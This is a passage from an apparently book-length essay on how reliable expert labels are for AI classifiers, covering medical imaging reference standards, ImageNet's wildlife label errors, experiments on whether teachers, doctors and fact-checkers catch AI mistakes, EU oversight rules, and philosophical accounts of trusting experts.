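The information available to expert labellers may matter more than the number of labellers. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Dental Expertise in Diagnosing Periapical Pathosis* (2026), a test of ChatGPT-5 on dental X-rays, three specialists judged the same images as the AI and took a majority vote when they could not agree. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (2025) relied on one radiologist, who also used any available CT scans, laboratory results and clinical history. Two more radiologists looking only at the chest X-ray could have corrected her mistakes, but they would have missed any findings visible only on the CT scan.

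A consensus can also hide how much the experts first disagreed. In *Beyond Cancer Detection* (2025), five breast radiologists independently rated how strongly normal breast tissue showed up after an injection of contrast dye. Their agreement was only 0.54 on kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They then settled their differences, and the agreed ratings became the "ground truth" for training and testing a model. For *Diagnostic Performance of ChatGPT-4o in Analyzing Oral Mucosal Lesions* (2025), by contrast, five clinicians discussed each of 110 images until they were unanimous, and the researchers kept no individual ratings, so nobody can now tell which images were hard.

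Datasets can leave out cases on which experts disagree. In *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (2025), two radiologists labelled mammograms with access to medical records, earlier images and biopsies from the following 12 months. The dataset included only the cases on which both agreed. A tool may perform better on these cases than it would in a clinic, where unclear cases also occur.

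### Patients who never have a biopsy

Doctors take biopsies mainly from patients who already look ill. In the same mammography study, tissue samples confirmed the malignant cases, but the benign labels were based only on the two radiologists' agreement. This difference can distort a tool's score.

Suppose 100 women in a screening programme have breast cancer. Radiologists spot 88 of the cancers, and biopsies confirm them. The other 12 women seem healthy, so nobody takes a biopsy and their mammograms are labelled "benign". (The figure is realistic, since Lebovitz and colleagues cite an estimate that initial mammograms in the United States miss up to 12 per cent of breast cancers.) Two AI tools are then tested against these labels, and neither flags any healthy woman. The first flags all 100 women with cancer, and 12 of its flags count as false alarms. The second repeats the radiologists' mistakes,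 flags only the 88, and gets a perfect score.

Biopsies on a random sample of apparently healthy women would expose the problem, but few doctors would agree to perform them. The practical alternative is to check the women's records a year or more later, when some of the 12 cancers will have been diagnosed. But a slow-growing tumour may still be undetected by then, and a patient who never returns may have recovered or gone to another doctor.

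Researchers can also limit a study to patients whose tissue a pathologist has examined. *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia* (2026), a study of growths on the surface of the eye, used pathology reports as its main standard. Three specialists also reached a consensus on each case without seeing those reports. The researchers measured agreement with the specialists separately from agreement with pathology, so it is possible to check whether a tool that agrees with the specialists is also correct. But results from such patients may not apply to people whose growths looked too harmless to remove.

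### Do newer medical tools face better tests?

Some recent studies use much better standards than the hospital did in its pilots. For *Evaluating artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of hip fractures* (2026), three radiologists and two orthopaedic surgeons drew on follow-up X-rays, CT and MRI scans where available, and hospital records, without seeing the AI's output. By contrast, *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service for the Simultaneous Assessment* (2025), which covers 16 findings on 229 CT examinations, relied on the consensus of two senior radiologists who reviewed the same scans. These studies show that researchers were still using image-only panels in 2025 and 2026, but they are not a random sample, so they cannot show whether standards have improved overall.

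In a larger survey of whether medical AI helps patients, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial. In 28 of those trials the main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patients' health, and in three it was something that matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices and three of the linked trials.

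The other devices may still have had good labels. A developer could test a cancer detector against biopsies and still have no evidence that patients live longer because of it. Abulibdeh and colleagues also found the trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they could have missed some. But a hospital that wants to know whether a device improves care will usually find no published trial. Published studies also often omit details readers need. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (2026) reports average compliance of 63 per cent with CLAIM, a voluntary reporting checklist for research on AI in medical imaging.

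### What the FDA asks about labels

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 defines a reference standard as the "best available representative truth" about a patient's condition. This allows a panel of clinicians to provide the standard where nothing better exists. When a panel is used, the agency asks how many clinicians took part, what qualifications they had and what information the maker withheld from them. It also asks how much their verdicts varied, both between clinicians and when the same clinician judged a case twice. It recommends that labellers work without knowing one another's decisions, and that the product information given to users describe the expertise behind the reference standard.

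Answers to these questions would have warned the hospital's managers about several of the problems they discovered for themselves. But the recommendations are not binding, and the FDA put the final version on its second-priority list for the 2026 fiscal year. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software in January 2026.

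The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) puts the number of AI devices authorised in the United States at about 1,450. Makers of most of them had to show that the device was "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Abulibdeh and colleagues warn that gaps in evidence can pass down a series of such comparisons, much as a wrong label passes down a chain of deference.

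In an August discussion paper, the FDA (2026) proposed a different approach for devices that use generative AI. Its "competency assessment", loosely inspired by how physicians train and qualify, would combine benchmark tests with a clinical check. Medical training examines how a student works through a case as well as the final answer, so the assessment could capture some know-how, though someone would still have to decide what counts as competent.

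### Who counts as an expert?

The hospital's managers could usually find out who had labelled a tool's data, but readers of machine-learning papers often can't. Díaz and Smith found no explicit definition of "expert" in nearly half of the papers they reviewed, and in 29 papers they could not infer one from the context either. The most common grounds for calling someone an expert were profession (31 papers), education or certification (30) and work experience (20). One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate, while another paper's experts were engineers with more than ten years' experience of maintaining machines.

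Díaz and Smith searched only paper titles for phrases such as "domain expert", and some of the papers they found date from the 1990s, so their figures do not measure current practice across the field. Still, readers would most expect a definition of "expert" in a paper that mentions experts in its title.

Only 18 of the papers involved experts in more than one phase of development. An expert who only labels has little chance to object that a category makes no sense or that a photograph doesn't show enough to judge from. Such objections also draw on expertise, and developers miss them when they ask only for labels.

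### When the labellers were not experts

ImageNet-1k is a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers have used since 2010 to train and compare image classifiers. More than a quarter of the categories are wild animals, but its makers consulted no wildlife experts, who could have labelled many of the pictures correctly. The makers gathered pictures through Google Image Search, which relies on descriptions by whoever took the photograph, and members of the public then confirmed the labels.

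For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) recruited 20 specialists to check the 13,450 wildlife photographs in the part of ImageNet-1k that researchers use for scoring. They found that 12.3 per cent had the wrong label. The error rate ranged from 7 per cent for birds to 27 per cent for reptiles. In 16 of the 269 wildlife categories, at least half the photographs were mislabelled.

| Category | Wrong pictures | What many of them showed |
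|---|---|---|
| Black-footed ferret | 98% | Pet ferrets, a different species |
| Kit fox | 92% | Young foxes of other species |
| Goldfinch (the European species) | 90% | American goldfinches |
| Centipede | 60% | Millipedes and furry caterpillars |
| Leaf beetle | 52% | Other beetles sitting on leaves |
| Crane | 22% | Herons and egrets |

(For the ferrets, the paper also gives a count of 48 wrong pictures out of 50, which would be 96 per cent.)

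Several of these mistakes come from the names. A young fox of any species is called a "kit", so a labeller who knew that might accept any picture of a cub as a kit fox. As Putnam's account would predict, "kit fox" still refers to a single species however the labellers understood it, so their labels were false.

A classifier that identified every animal correctly would be marked wrong on about 12 per cent of the wildlife pictures, or roughly 3.3 per cent of the whole test. That could easily change the ranking of leading classifiers, whose scores often differ by very little. About 12 per cent of the wildlife categories also overlap with others, which better labellers would not have fixed. For example, "meerkat" and "mongoose" are separate categories, although a meerkat is a mongoose.

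The audit also relies on a panel's judgement of photographs. One to three specialists checked each group of animals, and ties counted in favour of the original label, so the true error rate may be somewhat higher. Two bird specialists tried to name the exact species in each bird picture and succeeded for 86.8 per cent. The other pictures either did not show the features needed to identify the species or showed birds that nobody can identify from an image alone.

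For each picture, the specialists could answer only "yes", "no" or "maybe" to the label. One of them sent Luccioni and Rolnick a long message about whether a katydid, a relative of the grasshopper, counts as a cricket. It does under a broad definition but not under a narrow one, and British speakers call katydids "bush-crickets". Someone who received only the "yes" or "no" would not know that the answer depended on which definition the specialist had used.

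The specialists' work cost nearly $10,000 at about $50 an hour, or about 200 hours. Correcting the labels they rejected would not fully fix the collection, because many of the pictures show animals that don't fit any of its 1,000 categories.

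## Do human reviewers catch a classifier's errors?

The specialists who audited ImageNet's wildlife photographs knew the animals and were looking for mistakes. Many organisations expect their staff to check a classifier's outputs in much the same way, reading each one before it takes effect and correcting any errors. In several recent experiments, researchers have measured how well people do this.

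### Teachers and a wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. The researchers preregistered it, filing their plan publicly in advance. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10.

For about half the teachers, four of the answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was three points too harsh. For the others, only one answer was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was three points too lenient. Within each group, a random half read that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest read that an AI system had. The teachers then gave the mark they thought the work deserved.

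| Mark shown | Average distance from the fair mark if a colleague gave it | If an AI gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

For harsh marks, the AI label made the teachers less accurate. The averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14 per cent. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the teachers, such as age and subject, the estimate rose to 0.30 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is the 22 per cent they report. For lenient marks they found no clear difference, but the confidence interval for those marks is wide enough to include an effect of the same size.

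The label explains only a small part of the problem. These reviewers were qualified, and could find the fair mark by counting the right answers on a list. Even so, when a colleague had given the harsh mark, their own marks were off by nearly half the original error. They did worse with lenient marks, perhaps because some were reluctant to give a student 2 out of 10. Every teacher saw a suggested 5, so the experiment can't show how much of this came from the suggestion. But it does show that reviewers can leave errors uncorrected even when they have the expertise and the answers.

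Rigissa Megalokonomou says teachers accepted the AI's harsh marks because, when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence" (Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*). The evidence for this is weak. The teachers rated the original marker only after giving their own mark, so the ratings may partly reflect what they had just done. They also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's, whether the marks were harsh or lenient. In an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou called this gap between what teachers said and did the most surprising finding.

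The effect was largest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. These comparisons are less certain than the main result, but they don't suggest that a school's most enthusiastic AI users will be its best reviewers.

Marking good work too harshly is a realistic error for an AI. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that when leading AI models marked more than 750 undergraduate essays, they gave the same degree class as human markers only about half the time and often misjudged the best and worst essays. Giving a brilliant essay an average mark is the kind of mistake that the Greek teachers were more likely to leave uncorrected when it came from an AI.

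### Checking figures against a rule

A reviewer also has to know what counts as an error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each worker had to accept or reject one figure for each of ten tables. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted mistakes in some.

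| What was wrong with the figure | Reviewers who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| A slip such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the table, but for another year or type of emission | 77% |
| It broke one of the rules for which figures count | 31% |
| Nothing, but it took specialist knowledge to see that | 21% |

Every screen showed the rules at the bottom. In the last two rows, the reviewers did worse than chance, so they were being misled rather than guessing. Each of those rows probably rests on one table, so they show how badly review can go but not how often it goes that badly.

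The researchers scored each worker on the last seven tables, four of which contained a mistake. Workers were correct about two-thirds of the time. Someone who rejected every figure without looking would have scored 57 per cent.

Beck and colleagues offered half the workers a chance of a bonus for accuracy, but this made no clear difference. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, perhaps because some workers did not notice the early mistakes. Workers who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Only 1,230 of the workers answered the questions about their attitudes.

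Some workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures and so missed more errors, which the researchers present as a warning about giving reviewers extra work. But they also rejected fewer correct figures, and they were right slightly more often, 68 per cent of the time against 66 per cent for the other workers. Whether the extra step is a mistake therefore depends on which kind of error does more harm, as does a company's choice of threshold for a mushroom app.

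### Doctors who gave an AI too little weight

In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) found the opposite problem among 372 Danish family doctors. The doctors read descriptions of patients who might have a bacterial urinary infection. Antibiotics work against these infections but not against many other conditions with similar symptoms, and a laboratory needs two to four days to tell them apart. The doctors estimated the probability of a bacterial infection, saw a test result, and estimated the probability again.

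Some doctors received a result from a dipstick, a strip they routinely use to test urine, and the others received one from an imaginary AI tool that drew on the patient's records. The researchers told both groups that their test detected 80 per cent of infections and had a false positive rate of 40 per cent, so a given result should have changed a doctor's estimate by the same amount whichever test it came from.

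The dipstick changed the doctors' estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points. The AI tool changed them by about 11, or 41 per cent less. Much of the difference came from the 34 per cent of doctors in the AI group who ignored the tool almost completely, compared with 7 per cent who ignored the dipstick.

The doctors also misinterpreted the AI's results. Suppose a doctor thinks an infection is 50 per cent likely. With these error rates, a positive result should raise the estimate to 67 per cent and a negative one lower it to 25 per cent, so the negative result is more informative. The doctors allowed for this with the dipstick, but they treated the AI's positive and negative results as equally informative and gave too little weight to the negative ones. They were then more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

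In another test, the doctors saw both results, and some read that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. Those doctors still responded almost as strongly as doctors who thought the two results were independent. The official would make the same mistake if she counted three databases as separate sources when all three had copied the same field guide.

It is reasonable to discount the stated accuracy of an unfamiliar tool, as the disappointing hospital pilots showed. Many of the doctors also said they did not understand how the AI worked. But the researchers had asked them to assume that the tool was clinically approved, and on average the doctors estimated the dipstick's accuracy to be slightly lower than the figures they were given for the AI. If they had believed those figures, they should have found the AI at least as useful as a dipstick.

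### Fact-checkers who looked less and overruled more

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the same people put in less effort and made too little use of the AI. In the first stage, 1,501 participants each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw a probability from GPT-4o that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70 per cent of the statements rated 70 per cent likely to be true were true.

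Participants were right 73.5 per cent of the time, and would have been right 73.3 per cent of the time by always following the AI. The scores are close only because participants' gains on some cases cancelled out their losses on others. When the AI gave a probability of 50 per cent, following it was no better than tossing a coin, but participants were right 62 per cent of the time. When it gave a probability below about 33 per cent or above 69 per cent, participants did worse than they would have by following it.

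They also spent about 40 per cent less time on statements that the AI rated as certainly true than on those where its confidence was lowest. Although they looked less carefully when the AI's confidence was high, they still overruled it too often, so less effort does not necessarily mean more agreement.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in what they knew or had found, rather than to distrust of the AI. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29 per cent were true. The conclusion relies on a mathematical model of what each person privately knew, so it is less certain than the accuracy figures. It also may not apply to the Danish doctors, many of whom said they distrusted the tool.

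In a second stage, the researchers compared several ways of dividing the work:

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People without the AI's probability | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI where it is confident, people without its help elsewhere | 74.7% |
| The AI where it is confident, people who see its probability elsewhere | 74.9% |

Having people review every statement was therefore worse than using the AI alone. The best arrangement used people only where the AI was unsure, and telling them the AI's probability then added almost no benefit. The gain from involving people may also shrink as models improve. The researchers estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best division of work would be only negligibly better than the AI alone.

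This approach still needs reliable labels to check whether statements rated 70 per cent likely are true 70 per cent of the time, and to determine where the AI should hand over to people. When the researchers checked 50 of the statements themselves, they disagreed with three of the labels and found too little information to settle three more.

### Relying too much and too little

Over-reliance means accepting an output that the reviewer's own evidence should have overturned, and under-reliance means giving an output less weight than it deserves. One habit can produce both. Suppose a teacher always averages her own mark and the AI's. If she would give 8 and the AI gives 5, she settles on 6.5. She has relied on the AI too much if the fair mark is 8, and too little if it is 5.

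The experiments also differ in which faults they could detect. The Greek teachers saw only wrong marks, so they had no chance to show under-reliance by rejecting a correct one. The Danish doctors judged invented patients with no true diagnosis, so the researchers could measure only how much a result changed the doctors' judgement. The fact-checkers saw both good and bad advice, and mainly failed to tell them apart. Making reviewers more trusting of all advice would reduce under-reliance but worsen over-reliance, and making them more suspicious would do the opposite.

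A reviewer is in effect a second classifier, one that sorts outputs into right and wrong. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, d the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of right outputs that she wrongly overrules. With two categories, review raises accuracy only if:

e × d > (1 − e) × f

If a classifier is wrong 5 per cent of the time, a reviewer improves its accuracy only if the share of wrong outputs she corrects is more than 19 times the share of right outputs she overrules. This threshold rises with the classifier's accuracy, which makes it harder to meet.

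Accuracy is not always the right goal, though. Suppose a mycologist reviews the 865 mushrooms that the mushroom app labelled edible, catches eight of the ten deadly ones, and wrongly rejects about 43 (5 per cent) of the other 855. Accuracy on the whole test falls from 94.5 to 91 per cent. Foragers would still be much better off, because they would avoid eight poisonings and lose only 43 meals.

Suppose someone on the official's staff who knows nothing about mushrooms replaces the mycologist and also rejects 5 per cent of the verdicts. He would still throw away about 43 edible mushrooms, but would have only about a 40 per cent chance of catching any of the ten deadly ones. For him d equals f, so his review lowers accuracy unless the app is wrong more than half the time. He could avoid this by approving everything, but then his review would add nothing.

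### When the reviewer cannot check

Philosophers disagree about what someone should do with the output of a system that is more reliable than they are. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes two positions. Preemptionists argue that the output should replace the user's own reasons, because mixing in her less reliable opinion will only move her away from the better source. On the total evidence view, she should give the output heavy weight but consider it together with everything else she knows.

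Lange defends the second view. A system may have missed something the user knows, and it gives no sign of uncertainty when it is wrong. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis is also left with no reasons she understands. Lange thinks these problems also arise with human experts but are worse with AI, because people may come to see a successful system as infallible.

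Probability theory supports weighing the user's judgement against the AI's confidence when the user has real evidence. Suppose a fact-checker's own research is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the AI, and true and false statements are equally common. Her opinion then carries odds of about 2.3 to 1. She should keep it if the AI gives the opposite answer with 60 per cent confidence (1.5 to 1), but defer if the AI's confidence is 95 per cent (19 to 1). The best policy in the fact-checking experiment followed the same pattern. The argument for replacement therefore holds only when the AI is confident.

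The official is in a different position because she has no evidence of her own to weigh against the app's verdict. The app labels the mushroom "edible", and in its test about one such verdict in 87 was wrong. The mushroom looks harmless to her in the photograph, but a death cap probably would have too, so the chance of error is still about one in 87. With no other evidence, weighing the verdict gives the same answer as letting it replace her reasons. Lange accepts that replacement is particularly compelling for a layperson with no reasons of her own. The total evidence view may do harm here if it encourages her to treat a hunch as evidence.

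More of the view survives in the four situations where Lange would have people withhold or reconsider their deference:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has been validated.
- There are signs of bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system may not have considered.

The first three concern the app and its rivals, so the official can act on them without being able to identify mushrooms. For example, she could refuse to approve an app for Japan if the company had tested it only on European species. The fourth may not need expertise either, since a forager whose dog fell ill after eating from the same patch knows something that isn't in the photograph. But the official usually has to take someone's word for where the company tested the app and how often it failed, so she still defers to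 others about the app's record, if not about the mushroom.

In its final form, Lange's rule is also closer to replacement than its name suggests, because users who find none of the four problems defer without any weighing. Lange argues that his approach would help experts keep their skills, since they must stay alert for such problems. That is a good reason for a mycologist to keep studying specimens, but it doesn't apply to the official, who has no such skill to lose.

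### Trusting an opaque system as people trust experts

In *AI and the expert*, Ross (2022) notes that patients rarely understand their doctor's reasoning and trust it because licensing boards and other institutions vouch for the doctor. Ross argues that people could responsibly use opaque AI, whose workings nobody can fully follow, if similar institutions vouched for it.

She adapts Hardwig's conditions for deferring to experts so that they apply to opaque systems. The task should not already have been done on the same scale by people or a more transparent system, no transparent system should be able to do it as well, and the opaque system should be impossible to explain in the time available. The benefits must also outweigh the harm of failure and of leaving the task undone. These conditions would rule out some systems already in use, since a company could not use an opaque classifier merely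 because that was cheaper than explaining it.

The harder question is how an institution would know that a system deserves its approval, since AI certificates lack the long record behind doctors' licences. Ross tentatively suggests measuring an AI's experience in epochs, or passes through its training data, instead of years. This is a poor substitute because a classifier that goes through the same mislabelled photographs a thousand times learns nothing about whether the labels are right, whereas a doctor can see whether patients get better or worse.

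Ross also proposes building several models with different designs and training data and checking whether they agree. Agreement would be good evidence if the models were independent, but Hossain and colleagues found that models from different companies can share most of their mistakes.

Ross would still keep people involved, to make value judgements and to watch for biased outcomes. Someone can watch for bias without being able to judge individual cases. For example, an auditor who knows nothing about lending can compare how often a system refuses people from different neighbourhoods and ask about a large difference. The auditor could not tell from this comparison which refusals were wrong, but could use it to suggest where an expert should look.

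### What Article 14 asks of reviewers

Human review is also a legal requirement. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even with Humans in the Loop*, describes it as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI. In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" systems, including AI for evaluating students' work, so that people can oversee them effectively.

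Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine too much. Article 14 does not mention the opposite tendency, to rely on it too little, which the Danish doctors showed. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

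For systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must generally each verify a match before anyone acts on it. The second check adds much less if both people first see the same suggested match.

The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. EU lawmakers have since agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as education and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

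Article 14 concerns what reviewers are able to do and sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. The Greek teachers understood the exercise, had a list of the right answers and were free to change the mark. A school could give its staff all of this and still end up with marks wrong by more than a point.

Ben Green made a broader criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), written before the Act was final. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are generally unable to do the oversight these policies call for. As a result, he wrote, the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. A reviewer who approves a bad output is easy to blame, even if nobody could have expected her to spot the mistake.

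The newer experiments support much of the first claim, although the fact-checkers did improve on the AI's answers where its confidence was low. Because human review can work in some cases, the most useful part of Green's argument is his remedy. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before using the algorithm. An education ministry that wanted AI marking would have to mix some wrongly marked exercises into its teachers' normal work and count how many they corrected.

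## When is it good enough to rely on labellers?

An education ministry can plant wrong marks among its teachers' work because the right marks are easy to establish. The food-safety official doesn't have known correct labels for the mushroom photographs, so she can't judge the mycologists by looking at theirs. Socrates raises the same difficulty in Plato's *Charmides* when he asks whether anyone could tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

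### What a novice can find out about experts

Hardwig called a layperson's trust in an expert blind. Goldman replied in *Experts* (2001) that a novice who hears two experts disagree can often find evidence about which to believe without learning their subject. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, the two experts' credentials and reputations among other experts, their interests and biases, and their track records.

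Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, because she usually cannot tell whether the premises are true. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first may know more, but this is weak evidence because a well-coached witness also sounds quick and sure.

Headcounts can mislead too. Suppose mycologist X has labelled a mushroom edible and mycologist Y then agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the label is right by:

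P(Y agrees, given that X is right) / P(Y agrees, given that X is wrong)

If Y repeats whatever X says, Y will agree whether X is right or wrong, so Y's agreement doesn't change the odds that X is right. Goldman points out that the same holds if Y agrees with X 80 per cent of the time, provided the rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to reject X's wrong labels than the right ones, so agreement among a few experts who check one another can be better evidence than agreement among many followers. Credentials have a similar weakness, because a degree mostly shows that other experts in the same field approved of someone.

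A novice can often find out what an expert stands to gain. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The official should ask who pays the mycologists. But she will find it hard to notice a bias that the whole field shares, such as a habit of overstating results to win funding.

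Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence. He argued that people who can't answer a question themselves can sometimes still check an expert's answer, because a claim that only experts can judge today may become one that anyone can judge later. In 2000, few people could have said whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see for themselves. Likewise, a car owner who doesn't know what is wrong with the engine can tell whether it starts after the repair.

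Such successes are rarely luck if there were many ways to be wrong. A mechanic who guesses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the one faulty part out of 1,000, which is about the same as the chance of guessing ten yes-or-no answers correctly in a row (1 in 1,024). A labeller who chooses between "deadly" and "edible" is much more likely to be right by luck, and so needs a longer record. Once the official has confirmed that a few experts are competent, she can place some trust in the people they train or recommend. The main limit is practical. A juror, for example, has no chance to look up how often two opposing witnesses have been right.

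### Fields with an outsider's test and fields without one

Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, asks which fields allow this kind of check. Some have what could be called an outsider's test, a result that lets non-experts tell whether an expert is competent. For example, anyone can see whether an axe-thrower hits the target. Sometimes the test covers a whole profession. Nguyen cannot assess an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but planes rarely crash, so he trusts the profession and therefore its licences. He calls such fields "obvious", but says some are less so than others. Checking an accountant, for instance, may take some algebra.

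In "subtle" fields, only an expert can tell good work from bad. Nguyen's examples include abstract expressionist painting, particle physics and number theory. An outsider may still be able to judge a subtle field through a linked one. The philosopher Philip Kitcher called this indirect calibration. For example, nuclear engineers rely on particle physics. Someone who understands neither subject can trust the engineers because their reactors and bombs work, and can trust the physicists because the engineers rely on them.

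A field with neither an outsider's test nor such a link is a "cognitive island". Nguyen thinks morality and aesthetics are likely examples, although he does not try to prove it. He also describes near-islands, where a test exists but outsiders can hardly use it. High-end finance before the mortgage crash may have been one.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that moral advice is useless because a novice cannot recognise a moral expert and an expert does not need one. Nguyen replies that hardly anyone who asks for advice is a complete novice, and that experts are not perfect. A teacher with sound judgement who must decide today whether to report a student for plagiarism may ask a friend who usually reaches the same conclusions much faster. Someone who knows that he often misjudges racial jokes can ask a friend whose judgement he has found reliable on other moral questions.

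Nguyen argues that people can recognise an adviser as better than themselves, because they need not count every disagreement as the adviser's mistake. He gives the example of a teacher who keeps producing arguments that change his mind. He judges each argument himself, but the better ones keep coming from her, so he has reason to think she knows more.

All of this works only for people whose judgement is already fairly good. An enraged racist will find a more fanatical racist impressive, take his advice and get worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and stresses that it can happen without laziness or bad faith, since the racist may check his views with advisers as conscientiously as anyone else. A bad mechanic's customer eventually notices that the car won't start, but the racist gets no comparable warning. Perhaps no field is completely isolated, and a guru's followers may notice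 that they have become poor and lonely, but they would need moral judgement to decide whether that counts against the guru.

Trusting everybody equally doesn't solve the problem either. Nguyen describes computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which simulated people let everyone influence them. Their beliefs became more accurate only under the assumption that confident people are more often right. Without that assumption, the most entrenched beliefs spread.

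### Labels that an outsider can confirm

A hospital board that cannot read mammograms can still check a radiologist's accuracy by comparing her verdicts with later biopsy results, which takes no medical training. Suppose it pulls 200 old reports on lumps that doctors later biopsied, and 80 of the lumps proved malignant. If the radiologist had called 72 of those malignant, along with 12 of the 120 benign ones, her detection rate is 90 per cent and her false positive rate is 10 per cent.

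The board still relies on pathologists, but they examine the tissue itself, so a blurred mammogram that misleads the radiologist does not mislead them. Their labels can also be checked against what happens to patients, because tumours they call aggressive more often spread and kill. This is indirect calibration in two steps, with the radiologist checked against the pathologist and the pathologist against patients' survival. It does not cover women who were never sent for a biopsy, but relying on these labels is reasonable for lumps that look suspicious.

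A classifier can also learn from labels that no expert could have supplied by looking at the image. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained one on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. They labelled each photograph with facts from the patient's records, including sex. Eye doctors knew of no way to tell a man's retina from a woman's, yet the classifier predicted sex with an AUC of about 0.97 on patients it had not trained on.

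Nobody overseeing that classifier has to defer to a retina expert, because the labels came from patients' records and not from anyone's reading of the photographs. An overseer who doubts the records could ask a sample of patients. The remaining errors are mostly clerical, and the clerks had not seen the retinas, so their mistakes follow no visual pattern that the classifier could learn.

The score does not show which features of a photograph the classifier uses. An unusual camera at a clinic that saw mainly women could mislead it, like the ruler beside the melanomas. But an outsider can also test for this by trying the classifier on photographs from a clinic that uses one camera for everybody. She would only need to know how the clinic took its pictures and which patients were women.

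### Labels that depend on the labeller's own view

Social media companies train misinformation classifiers on posts that people have already labelled. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* describes a circular problem in this process. To know that the posts are misinformation, developers must know that whoever selected them was reliable, which they can only know if they already know that the posts are misinformation. Without an independent way to establish either, developers cannot easily get started.

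The paper's main example is the phrase "killer vaccine". The European Medicines Agency has recorded about one reported death per 100,000 doses of Covid-19 vaccine, though the vaccine did not necessarily cause these deaths. The paper counts the phrase as misinformation mainly because the phrase implies a standard of safety that people hardly use for anything else. An outsider could check the count of reports, and over time researchers can estimate how many deaths the vaccines caused, but no later event will show that a phrase was misleading.

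Developers could let expert consensus decide the labels, but they must then choose which consensus to use. If they use only findings that will almost certainly last, such as the double helix structure of DNA, they will have few labels on disputed questions, and a classifier could do well on the settled findings while failing elsewhere. If they adopt broad rules of good science, such as requiring that other teams can repeat a result, they may mislabel sound research from fields where those rules fit badly.

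The circle is a real problem, but it does not affect every label. An outsider can check the label "This post gives the wrong date for the election", so a platform can reasonably rely on fact-checkers for such claims. *Who Checks the Fact-Checkers?* prefers an alternative in which journalists, bloggers and campaign groups contest one another's claims, but this also requires trusting that people who specialise in passing on information tend to become good at it. Open argument does at least give people more chances to catch mistakes than a filter that removes posts before anyone can reply.

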